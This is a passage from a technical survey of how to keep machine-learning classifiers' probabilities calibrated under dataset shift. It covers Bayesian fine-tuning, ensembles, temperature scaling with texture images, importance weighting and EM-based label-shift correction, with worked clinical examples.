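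The wealth task has a similar problem. They measured how often the true value fell inside the model's predicted intervals, and averaged the gap between that frequency and the intended one over ten interval sizes. In new countries this error was 0.382 for a single network, 0.283 for an ensemble and 0.212 for rank-1 variational inference, in each case because the model was overconfident. But they had fixed the standard deviation of each network's prediction at 0.1, the value a single network reached when they let training adjust it. The single network's typical error was about 0.42 in familiar countries and 0.52 in new ones. It was therefore bound to be far too confident, and any method that added spread between predictions would look better.

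The other Bayesian methods gave uneven results. SNGP, which is meant to become less certain far from the training data, had an ECE of 0.160 on new cameras, worse than the ordinary network's. On treated cells, iVON had an ECE of only 0.009 because its confidence was close to its accuracy of 0.3%, but confidence estimates that low were of almost no use.

Laplace improved calibration on the animals, but in the worst region for land use it cut accuracy from 31.0% to 21.2% and raised ECE from 0.526 to 0.590. These poor results come partly from using only ten random samples per prediction. On treated cells, using 100 samples raised its accuracy from 1.0% to 6.1%. Daxberger and colleagues describe formulas that avoid sampling, but Seligmann and colleagues did not use them because they wanted to treat all the methods alike. Using too few samples doesn't fully explain the results, though, since even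 1,000 samples raised accuracy on land use only to about 24%.

### Fine-tuned text models

Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles of DistilBERT models were almost exactly as accurate and as confident as single models. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members, which start from the same pretrained weights, end up with nearly the same solution, so their predictions differ little.

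That can't be the whole explanation, because the members of the image ensembles also shared a pretrained starting point, apart from a new last layer, and the ensembles still helped. The toxic-comment models also trained for nearly as long as the animal networks, 84,000 steps compared with 97,000. Something about the architecture or the task must also matter, but two tasks with one language model are too few to tell which.

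Standard variational inference raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.5% on reviews by new reviewers and from 42.0% to 53.7% on the worst group of comments. Last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG gave no such gain on reviews. But variational inference also moved the signed error on reviews from −0.067 to −0.154, because average confidence rose by about 13 points and accuracy by only 4. An ensemble of variational models was an exception to the failure of ensembles, reaching 70.9% accuracy with a signed error of −0.105 and the best negative log-likelihood of all the methods, 0.748.

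On the toxic comment data, a single model was well calibrated on average, with 91.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.012, but its ECE on the worst group was 0.353. SWAG reduced the signed calibration error on that group from −0.353 to −0.184, but only by being less confident everywhere, which left it underconfident by 15 percentage points overall.

However, the worst-group figure overstates the problem because each of the 16 groups combines a demographic with a correct label, such as toxic comments that mention a particular religion. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model calls ten comments harmless with 90% confidence, and one of them is toxic. In a group that contains only toxic comments, every such prediction is wrong, so some of the gap would appear even with perfect calibration.

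### Batch normalisation and the tumour slides

Seligmann and colleagues left out a seventh task, finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, after tracing much of the drop in performance to batch normalisation. This common type of layer rescales each signal $h$ inside a network to a standard average and spread:

$$h' = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of images during training, but in use it normally applies averages of them stored during training. If a signal averages 5 at the old hospitals and 7 at the new one, with a spread of 1, the normalised signal at the new hospital averages 2 instead of 0, and every later layer receives inputs it was not trained for.

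Computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the new hospital's own slides closed the accuracy gap between familiar and new hospitals and improved calibration, without labels or a Bayesian method. Seligmann and colleagues did the same in their other networks with such layers, so this problem doesn't distort the results above. However, the remedy requires a batch of slides from the new hospital, which a doctor with only one slide to classify doesn't have.

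### Larger language models

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure of ensembles may be peculiar to DistilBERT, and that nearly all their results apply only to fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026 tested Bayesian fine-tuning on much larger language models. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

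$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million. Bayesian versions treat only the adapter as uncertain. One of them, BLoB, learns a mean and a spread for each number in the adapter's matrix $A$.

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on elementary science questions, then tested it on harder science questions and on computer science, engineering, law and health. Their method describes each of the two thin matrices through a smaller random matrix and learns a flexible distribution over the smaller one. The checkpoint ensemble averages several snapshots from one training run.

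| ECE | Familiar questions | Harder science questions | Average of the four other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.098 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 0.047 | 0.177 | 0.307 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.054 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Laplace on the whole adapter | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.172 |
| BLoB | 0.038 | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.182 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.081 | 0.152 |

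The checkpoint ensemble halved the error on familiar questions but reduced it only slightly on the four distant subjects. Several Bayesian methods did much better on those subjects, though temperature scaling did about as well as most of them. Small differences in this table mean little because the rows don't all describe the same trained models. Temperature scaling can't change a model's answers, yet Lin and colleagues list a different accuracy for it than for the ordinary adapter on five of the six shifted datasets.

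None of the methods made the probabilities very useful on the distant subjects. The questions have four options, so assigning 25% to each yields a negative log-likelihood of 1.39. The ordinary adapter averaged 2.08, which is much worse, and Bayesian-LoRA averaged 1.28, which is only slightly better.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of test because the results depend mostly on what the model knew before fine-tuning. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the harder science questions only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They also trained real ensembles of ten adapters, each from a different random start. On those questions, after training on questions of the same kind, the ensemble lowered ECE from 0.079 to 0.065, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.028 and BLoB to 0.030. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights,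 the ensemble lowered ECE from 0.363 to 0.245, and BLoB lowered it to 0.045. Ensembles of fine-tuned language models can therefore help, but here they helped much less than methods that need less compute to train.

Bayesian fine-tuning also has a larger advantage when there is less training data. After training on 160 examples, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.264 on a commonsense reasoning test with an ordinary adapter and 0.126 with BLoB. After training on 10,234 examples, the figures were 0.053 and 0.035.

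Samplawski and colleagues tested a shift in the inputs by adding increasing noise to medical scans and testing an eight-billion-weight vision model on yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy fell sharply with every method. At the strongest noise, ordinary adapters produced wrong answers with high confidence, while BLoB, Laplace and two other Bayesian methods produced them with much lower confidence. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The comparison covered only wrong answers, so a model with equally low confidence in its right answers would have scored just as well.

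## Recalibration with only training-like data, tested on eight image tasks

Temperature scaling was competitive with Bayesian fine-tuning in the tests on language models, and it needs only a few hundred labelled examples. But people usually recalibrate a network before deploying it, when their only labelled examples resemble the training data. For instance, a hospital with a new scanner has scans with confirmed diagnoses from its old scanner, but perhaps no scans from the new one.

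In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers, recalibrated them without any shifted images, and measured their calibration on images with natural shifts.

| Task | Classes | Change in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density, from mammograms | 4 | Other scanners |
| Disease or none, from chest X-rays | 2 | Other scanners, patients and disease rates |
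| Diabetic eye disease, from retinal photographs | 5 | Other cameras, countries and disease rates |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 2 | Hospitals with different staining |
| Wildlife | 182 | New camera locations |
| Broad classes of animal | 17 | Other subtypes of each class |
| Broad classes of animals and objects | 30 | Other subtypes of each class |
| Everyday things | 345 | Clip art, paintings and drawings instead of photographs |

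For each task, they trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four or five pretrained models. They used five training losses: the standard loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation (which rewards spread-out predictions), a combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation, and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently). They then compared ten post-hoc recalibration methods.

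After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than the standard one. The loss mattered more without recalibration. Among unrecalibrated networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation was more consistent than using either alone, and gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

### Texture images in the calibration set

The most effective recalibration for single networks used photographs of textures unrelated to the tasks. The idea came from energy-based calibration, a 2024 method that computes a separate temperature for each image from its logits. Its designers fitted it on both texture images and images like the training data. Roschewitz and colleagues added the same textures to ordinary temperature scaling to test whether the benefit came from the formula or the textures.

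1. Take the labelled held-out images from the original task.
2. Add about a tenth as many texture images.
3. Label each texture image with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes.
4. Fit one temperature to the combined set by minimising the usual loss.

The methods that used textures had the best calibration under shift on every task. Temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based calibration, and the differences between the methods that used textures were not statistically significant. The textures helped with medical scans as well as with ordinary photographs, which look more like the textures.

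*PseudoCal* (2023) explains that right answers lower the fitted temperature, which raises confidence, while wrong answers raise the temperature. A texture image labelled with equal probabilities also raises it, because the loss on that image is lowest when all classes get the same probability.

Suppose a network with $K$ classes always has the same confidence, even on textures, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. If a share $a$ of its held-out answers is right and there are $r$ texture images for each labelled one, fitting the temperature sets its confidence to

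$$\frac{a + r/K}{1 + r}$$

Recalibration treats the network's answer on each texture image as having a $1/K$ chance of being right. The table shows the result for a ten-class network that starts with 90% confidence and is right on 90% of familiar images and 60% of shifted ones.

| Texture images per labelled image | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
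| Confidence | 90% | 83% | 63% | 50% |
| ECE, familiar images | 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| ECE, shifted images | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The temperature is still the same for every image, so the textures lower confidence whether or not the data have shifted. This is why improving calibration under shift often worsens it on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks.

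Real networks differ in how confident they are about textures. The more confident a network is about them, the larger its loss and the higher its fitted temperature. Networks that are very confident about textures may also tend to be overconfident on shifted images, though the study didn't test this. If they do, their confidence on textures would help us estimate how much correction they need.

The best number of texture images varied between tasks, but a tenth was a good compromise for most of them. The researchers judged this partly from results on shifted images, which the hospital in our example wouldn't have.

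### Recalibrating ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three randomly chosen models. These were better calibrated under shift than single models, regardless of recalibration method. But adding textures often worsened the ensembles' calibration, both on familiar images and on the shifted mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides.

The study doesn't explain this, but the reason is probably the same as for mixup. Averaging and the textures both lower confidence, and together they can make the ensemble underconfident.

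Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while averaging first and then fitting one temperature usually gave better calibration on familiar images. For example, the two networks from the mixup example are each right on 95% of familiar images and agree less often on damaged ones.

If we recalibrate each network first, both have 95% confidence. Their average has an ECE of 0.045 on familiar pictures, where it is underconfident, and 0.115 on damaged ones. If we average first, fitting a temperature pushes confidence towards 100% on pictures where the networks agree, because on familiar data they are always right when they agree. ECE then falls to zero on familiar pictures but rises to 0.150 on damaged ones. Rahaman and Thiery's advice to average first is therefore sound for familiar data, but recalibrating first is safer if we expect a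 shift.

### The advantage of pretrained models

With every recalibration method, fine-tuned pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Ensembles of pretrained models, with a temperature fitted to each member before averaging, gave the best results overall.

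This may still be compatible with the 2021 result of Minderer and colleagues, who found that increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images hardly changed a network's ECE. The first million images may help a great deal even if the next 299 million add little. Minderer and colleagues compared different amounts of pretraining and measured ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, on shifted images, and some of their tasks had only about 35,000 training images. Some of their pretrained models had also been trained on web images, which include many paintings and drawings, so those models may have been trained on images similar to part of the test on everyday things.

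In the satellite tests by Lehmann and colleagues, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had about the same ECE on clean images as general-purpose encoders (0.034 compared with 0.038), but a higher ECE on average at every strength of cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. At the third strength of cloud, for example, their ECE was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the general-purpose encoders. The two groups also differed in architecture and training method, so the pretraining images may not be the cause.

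Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' internal representations change too little when the image degrades. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, representations of clean and damaged images scored about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others. If the representation barely changes, the confidence that the last layer computes from it is unlikely to drop much. The evidence is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable representations but made few overconfident errors.

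### A different temperature for each input

Under cloud, temperature scaling left the average ECE of these satellite encoders almost unchanged and raised that of the general-purpose encoders from 0.241 to 0.251. Some individual encoders changed more, with Prithvi's ECE falling by 0.066 and Swin-Tiny's rising by 0.069. Prithvi was probably overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny underconfident, so temperatures fitted without cloudy images would have lowered Prithvi's confidence and raised Swin-Tiny's.

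Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, proposed density-aware calibration, in which the temperature rises with an input's distance from the training data:

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x)$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance in layer $l$ between the input's representation and that of its $k$-th nearest training example, with $k$ between 10 and 200 depending on the dataset. The weights $w_l$ can't be negative, so a more distant input never gets more confidence from this correction. They are fitted on ordinary held-out data. With a single layer and a fitted temperature of $T = 0.6 + 0.8s$, an input at distance 0.5 would get a temperature of 1.0 and one at distance 1.0 would get 1.4.

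This method assumes that distance inside the network reflects how unreliable the network's answers are, which feature collapse can prevent. It also assumes that the relation between distance and error among familiar examples still holds farther out, where there are no labels to check it.

The assumptions held well enough for the method to improve calibration on artificially damaged images. Averaged over clean images and five strengths of damage, adding the method to temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.045 to 0.035 for a residual network on ImageNet and from 0.115 to 0.065 for an older design on CIFAR-100. For a third network, ECE stayed at 0.088. The results on natural shifts were mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration improved substantially on mammograms, changed little on chest X-rays and the two sets of broad classes, and worsened on tissue slides with some methods.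 *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies a version of the idea to 3D object detection.

Even a perfect measure of distance wouldn't tell us what to predict for a distant input. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, therefore ask the user to choose a fallback prediction $p_0$, and move from the network's prediction $p_f$ towards it as the distance $D(x)$ grows:

$$p(y \mid x) = \tau(D(x))\, p_f(y \mid x) + \bigl(1-\tau(D(x))\bigr)\, p_0(y \mid x)$$

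The weight $\tau$ can only fall as the distance increases, and it approaches zero at large distances. For classification, TrustMix blends logits instead of probabilities. Its default fallback uses the average and spread of the network's logits on the training data. Like density-aware calibration, TrustMix needs only ordinary held-out data for fitting.

The table compares the methods on clean images and on images with the strongest level of damage. The CIFAR-100 results use a wide residual network, and the ImageNet results use a vision transformer.

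| ECE | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, damaged | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.039 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Of the three methods, only TrustMix improved calibration on clean ImageNet images without worsening it on damaged ones. Its lead over temperature scaling on damaged CIFAR-100 images could be due to chance, since each method was run three times. TrustMix also didn't improve negative log-likelihood on damaged images compared with temperature scaling, so its advantage on those images is limited to calibration.

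Ziomek and colleagues checked whether distance indicates error. The rank correlation between distance and the network's loss was positive on every task, but it ranged from 0.49 for photographs of faces to 0.08 for predicting the power of a ship's engine. Removing the most distant examples from the held-out data usually harmed results under shift more than removing the same number at random. The method therefore learns from the least typical held-out examples, and it has little to learn from when the data contain few of them.

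### Weighting old examples with unlabelled new data

If the hospital already has unlabelled scans from the new machine, it can also use importance weighting, the correction for covariate shift that weights each labelled old example by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Nobody knows these distributions for images, but one can estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, and $g(x)$ for the probability that an input is old,

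$$w(x) = \frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)}$$

An old scan gets a weight of 4 if the second classifier gives it an 80% probability of being new, and a weight of 0.25 if that probability is 20%. One then fits the temperature to the weighted old scans.

Besides covariate shift, the method assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new data also occurs often enough in the old data. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* proves an upper bound on the calibration error in which the second classifier's error is multiplied by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. This factor is 14,641 when $U = 10$, so the bound is nearly useless when some new inputs are rare in the old data.

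To increase the overlap, the same paper adds a layer trained to make old and new inputs hard to distinguish while keeping the old classes apart. The last column below shows the results of weighting with this layer.

| ECE on the new data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Weighted | Weighted, with extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal digits to MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
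| MNIST to postal digits | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| MNIST to house numbers | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| Camera photographs to Amazon product images | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weighting alone helped greatly in the first row but made calibration worse than plain temperature scaling in the next two. In the last row, temperature scaling nearly doubled the error, and weighting barely changed that. There were only 74 held-out camera photographs, and if the network got almost all of them right, the fitted temperature would have made it very confident. The extra layer gave the best result in three of the four rows, but its results varied a lot between runs. For house numbers, the standard deviation was 0.056 around an average of 0.086, probably because the result depends on the estimated weights of the very few handwritten digits that resemble house numbers.

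*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* reports similarly uneven results on 12 transfers between art, clip art, product images and photographs. Compared with unweighted temperature scaling, weighting lowered ECE on six transfers and raised it on the other six. Weighting was more reliable with Platt scaling, which has more adjustable numbers. There it lowered ECE on 11 transfers and left the twelfth unchanged. In a separate test where the exact weights were known, adding enough noise to them made weighted calibration worse than no calibration. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) tries to reduce the mismatch by transforming old inputs to resemble the new ones before weighting them, but it produces sets of possible answers instead of probabilities.

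### What unlabelled data can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab's argument that unlabelled data can't reveal miscalibration also applies to accuracy. If a network that classifies scans as healthy or diseased is right on 90% of a new hospital's scans, reversing every scan's true label would lower its accuracy to 10% without changing the scans or the network's outputs.

The covariate shift assumption rules out such changes wherever the old and new data overlap. The hospital can partly check the overlap by training a second classifier to distinguish old scans from new ones. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, the overlap is clearly poor. But the hospital can't tell from unlabelled scans whether the same scan would still get the same diagnosis. With correct diagnoses for 100 randomly chosen new scans, it can estimate the network's accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage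 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

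## Recalibration when class frequencies change

Suppose a diagnostic model is calibrated at a clinic where 10% of patients have a disease, then used at another where 30% do. If the disease looks the same at both clinics, this is a label shift, and Bayes' rule gives an exact correction for the model's probabilities. The correction requires the new prevalence, which one can often estimate without any diagnoses from the new clinic.

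### The correction

Write $p$ for the old clinic and $q$ for the new one. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of inputs within each class at both:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}, \qquad q(x \mid y) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,q(x)}{q(y)}$$

Under label shift the left-hand sides are equal, so

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\; p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is the same for every class, so we don't need to know it. It is enough to multiply each class probability $p_k$ by its new frequency over its old one, $w_k = q(y=k)/p(y=k)$, and rescale the results to sum to one:

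$$q_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}$$

For a patient with a score of 0.50, the reweighted scores are $0.50 \times 0.30/0.10 = 1.5$ for disease and $0.50 \times 0.70/0.90 = 0.39$ for health. Dividing the disease score by their sum gives a corrected probability of disease of $1.5/1.89 = 0.79$.

| Score at the old clinic | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score at the new clinic | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

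With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds of disease by 3.86, which adds 1.35 to the logit. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because a logit of zero divided by any temperature is still zero, so a score of 0.50 stays at 0.50.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, confirmed this on 30 medical image tasks. They resampled the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Temperature scaling didn't keep the networks calibrated. Calibration error stayed close to zero when they also fitted a constant for each class and weighted the held-out examples by $w_k$, even if the prevalences they used were slightly wrong. This reduced the error rate by a quarter on average, compared with no recalibration. Of 53 papers that had used any of the same data, only one mentioned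 recalibration.

### Estimating the new frequencies from the model's answers

Medical records or surveys may provide the new prevalence. If they don't, one can estimate it from how often the model flags patients. Lipton, Wang and Smola analysed this method for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

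Suppose labelled data from the old clinic show that the model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Under label shift, these rates are the same at the new clinic. If the model flags 31% of patients there, the prevalence $\pi$ must satisfy $0.31 = 0.80\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)$, so

$$\pi = \frac{0.31 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.30$$

With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of old examples for which the model's answer is $i$ and the correct class is $j$. This table is the confusion matrix. If $\mu_i$ is the share of new examples with the answer $i$, then $\mu = Cw$, and the estimated weights are

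$$\hat{w} = C^{-1}\mu$$

Besides label shift, the method assumes that every class in the new data also occurs in the old data and that the matrix has an inverse. The matrix has no inverse if, for instance, the model's predictions have the same distribution for two classes.

The model needn't be calibrated or very accurate, but a weaker model gives a noisier estimate because any error in the share of flagged patients is divided by a smaller number. With 1,000 new patients and a divisor of 0.70, the standard error of the prevalence is about 2 percentage points. If the model flagged only 30% of patients with the disease, the divisor would be 0.20 and the standard error about 6 points. Even with a divisor of 0.70, the estimate would be an impossible −3% if the model happened to flag 8% of patients. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

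### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method that uses the model's probabilities instead of only its answers in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). The method is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting statistical models when some data are missing. Here, the missing data are the new patients' diagnoses.

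1. Take the old class frequencies as a first guess at the new ones.
2. Correct every new patient's probabilities using the current guess and the formula above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all new patients, and take the averages as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the model gives every flagged patient a score of 47% and every other patient 2.4%, matching the disease rates in those two groups at the old clinic. At the new clinic it flags 31% of patients, so the average score is $0.31 \times 0.47 + 0.69 \times 0.024 = 0.163$. The first round therefore raises the guess for the disease rate from 10% to 16.3%. The next three rounds raise it to 21.7%, 25.4% and 27.5%, and it approaches 30%.

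Each round makes the new data more probable under the estimated class frequencies. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum, but Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also global.

Saerens and colleagues tried both methods on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on equal numbers of examples from two classes, then tested them on data where one class made up 20%.

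| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Liver disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency estimated by EM (true value 20%) | 24.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| Frequency estimated from the confusion matrix | 31.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| Accuracy without correction | 67.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy after EM | 76.3% | 92.0% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy with the true frequencies | 78.3% | 92.6% | 79.1% |

Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened can slightly lower accuracy, so the recommended first step is to test whether the estimated class frequencies fit the new data significantly better than the old ones. In ten repetitions on artificial data, the test detected every real change and raised no false alarms.

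### Why the probabilities need a bias correction first

EM depends on the model's scores being calibrated at the old clinic. Suppose the model gives flagged patients a score of 0.60, although only 47% of them have the disease. EM would then estimate a prevalence of 15% among the old clinic's own patients, instead of the true 10%, and adjust the scores for a shift that never happened.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that neural networks often have this problem, and that temperature scaling doesn't solve it. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme together, so the average probability of a class can still differ from the frequency of that class. Their remedy adds a constant $b_k$ for each class:

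$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}$$

One fits $T$ and the constants together by minimising the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. The derivative of this loss with respect to $b_k$ is the average predicted probability of class $k$ minus the frequency of that class in the data. The derivative is zero at the minimum, so the average predicted probability of each class equals its frequency.

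They tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. For each CIFAR dataset, they trained ten networks, and for each network they drew ten sets of class frequencies at random and resampled the test images to match. For the retinal photographs, they changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% or 90%. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated weights for the strongest random shifts on CIFAR and for 90% healthy eyes, using the largest samples. The confusion-matrix methods use the network's predicted probabilities instead of only its top class, and the regularised version pulls the weights towards 1.

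| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, no calibration | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| EM, bias correction | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Confusion matrix, no calibration | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| Confusion matrix, bias correction | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Regularised confusion matrix, bias correction | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.022 |

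EM had the largest errors without calibration and generally the smallest with bias correction. One exception was CIFAR-100 with mild shifts and the largest sample, where the regularised confusion matrix had an error of 0.073, compared with 0.088 for EM.

Alexandari and colleagues also recommend using the model's average prediction on held-out data as the old frequency in EM, instead of the true frequency. For the model with the score of 0.60, this average is 12.2%, and EM then correctly finds no shift at the old clinic. When half the retinal photographs were of healthy eyes, EM with temperature scaling raised accuracy by 2.7 points using average predictions but lowered it by 65 points using true frequencies. With bias correction, accuracy rose by 4.6 points with either choice.

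The average prediction is also useful for a model that has no training data for the task, and so no old class frequencies. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options supplied by the user. Under simulated shifts, EM lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two tasks on which it was initially worst calibrated. ECE did not change significantly on the other three tasks, and recalibration with labelled examples reduced it much more than EM did.

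*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why EM does better after calibration. It proves that EM's estimates approach the true frequencies as the new sample grows if the model's full vector of probabilities is calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. With real data, adding new examples shrinks one part of the error but doesn't remove the part caused by miscalibration.

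They also showed that the confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration, because it treats all patients with the same answer alike, whether the model gave them a score of 0.55 or 0.99. When they restricted EM to this information, it performed about as well as the confusion-matrix method, just as both methods arrive at 30% in the clinic example. EM's advantage therefore comes from the finer scores rather than from maximising the likelihood. With those scores, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

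### Prediction sets

A model can return a set of classes, instead of a probability, that contains the right class with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Conformal prediction builds this set by adding classes, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold chosen using held-out labelled data. The guarantee is an average over all classes, so it can fail when their frequencies change. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 93% of healthy patients and 63% of patients with the disease. Coverage is 90% at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, but only 84% at one where 30% do.

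Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, offer two remedies. One weights the held-out examples by $w_k$ when setting the threshold, which restores the guarantee if the weights are exact. With estimated weights, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and coverage fell slightly short in a test on wine-quality data.

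The other remedy sets a separate threshold for each class. If the sets contain the right answer for 90% of healthy patients and for 90% of patients with the disease, coverage is 90% at any prevalence, so nobody has to estimate the new prevalence. However, this method requires enough labelled examples of every class and tends to produce larger sets. With only two classes, many sets may contain both, which doesn't help the doctor decide between them.

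Podkopaev and Ramdas also proved a bound showing that correcting probabilities can magnify their existing errors. For instance, if a patient's score at the old clinic is 0.02 but should be 0.03, the corrected score is 0.07 when it should be 0.11.

### When the disease looks different too

Suppose the prevalence at the new clinic is 30% as before, but the cases are milder and the model flags only 50% of them. It then flags $0.50 \times 0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.70 = 22\%$ of all patients, and the confusion-matrix method estimates a prevalence of $(0.22-0.10)/0.70 = 17\%$.

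| Probability of disease | Flagged patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 47% | 2.4% |
| Corrected with the estimated prevalence, 17% | 62% | 4.4% |
| Corrected with the true prevalence, 30% | 77% | 8.7% |
| True share with the disease | 68% | 19% |

Both corrections improve on the original scores, but patients the model doesn't flag are still at far higher risk than their scores indicate. Knowing the exact prevalence doesn't solve this, because the formula assumes that a negative result is as strong evidence against the condition as it was at the old clinic.

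The correction can also make calibration worse. If the prevalence stays at 10% but a harmless condition that resembles the disease raises the false positive rate to 20%, the model flags 26% of patients. The estimated prevalence is then 23%, and the correction raises the score of flagged patients from 47% to 70%, although only 31% of them have the disease.

Lipton and colleagues describe a way to check, using unlabelled data, the assumption that only the class frequencies have changed. The method weights the old examples by the estimated class ratios and tests whether the weighted inputs have the same distribution as the new ones. If they clearly differ, something else has changed.

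Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption holds. In the example with milder cases, suppose four in seven patients with the disease look like the old cases and the other three look exactly like healthy patients. The new patients' scans are then distributed as they would be under a pure label shift to a prevalence of 17%. No test on the scans alone can distinguish the two situations.

The direction of cause and effect gives some guidance on whether to assume label shift before any data arrive. Label shift is plausible when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. In weather forecasting the input causes the class, since today's conditions cause tomorrow's rain, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls label shift incoherent there. Even for diseases the assumption can fail, because tumours may look different across scanners and demographic groups,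 as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes.

Some researchers have therefore relaxed the assumption. *RLSbench* (2023) tests methods of adapting models when class frequencies change and the appearance of each class also varies naturally. It cites theoretical and empirical evidence that training a network to make its representations of old and new inputs indistinguishable can fail, although this approach often helped importance weighting under covariate shift. It can fail in the clinic example because, if the representations have the same distribution at both clinics, any classifier based on them flags the same share of patients at each, so its error rates at the two clinics must add up to at least 20%. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* presents an extension of EM related to a type of shift that combines label shift and covariate shift.

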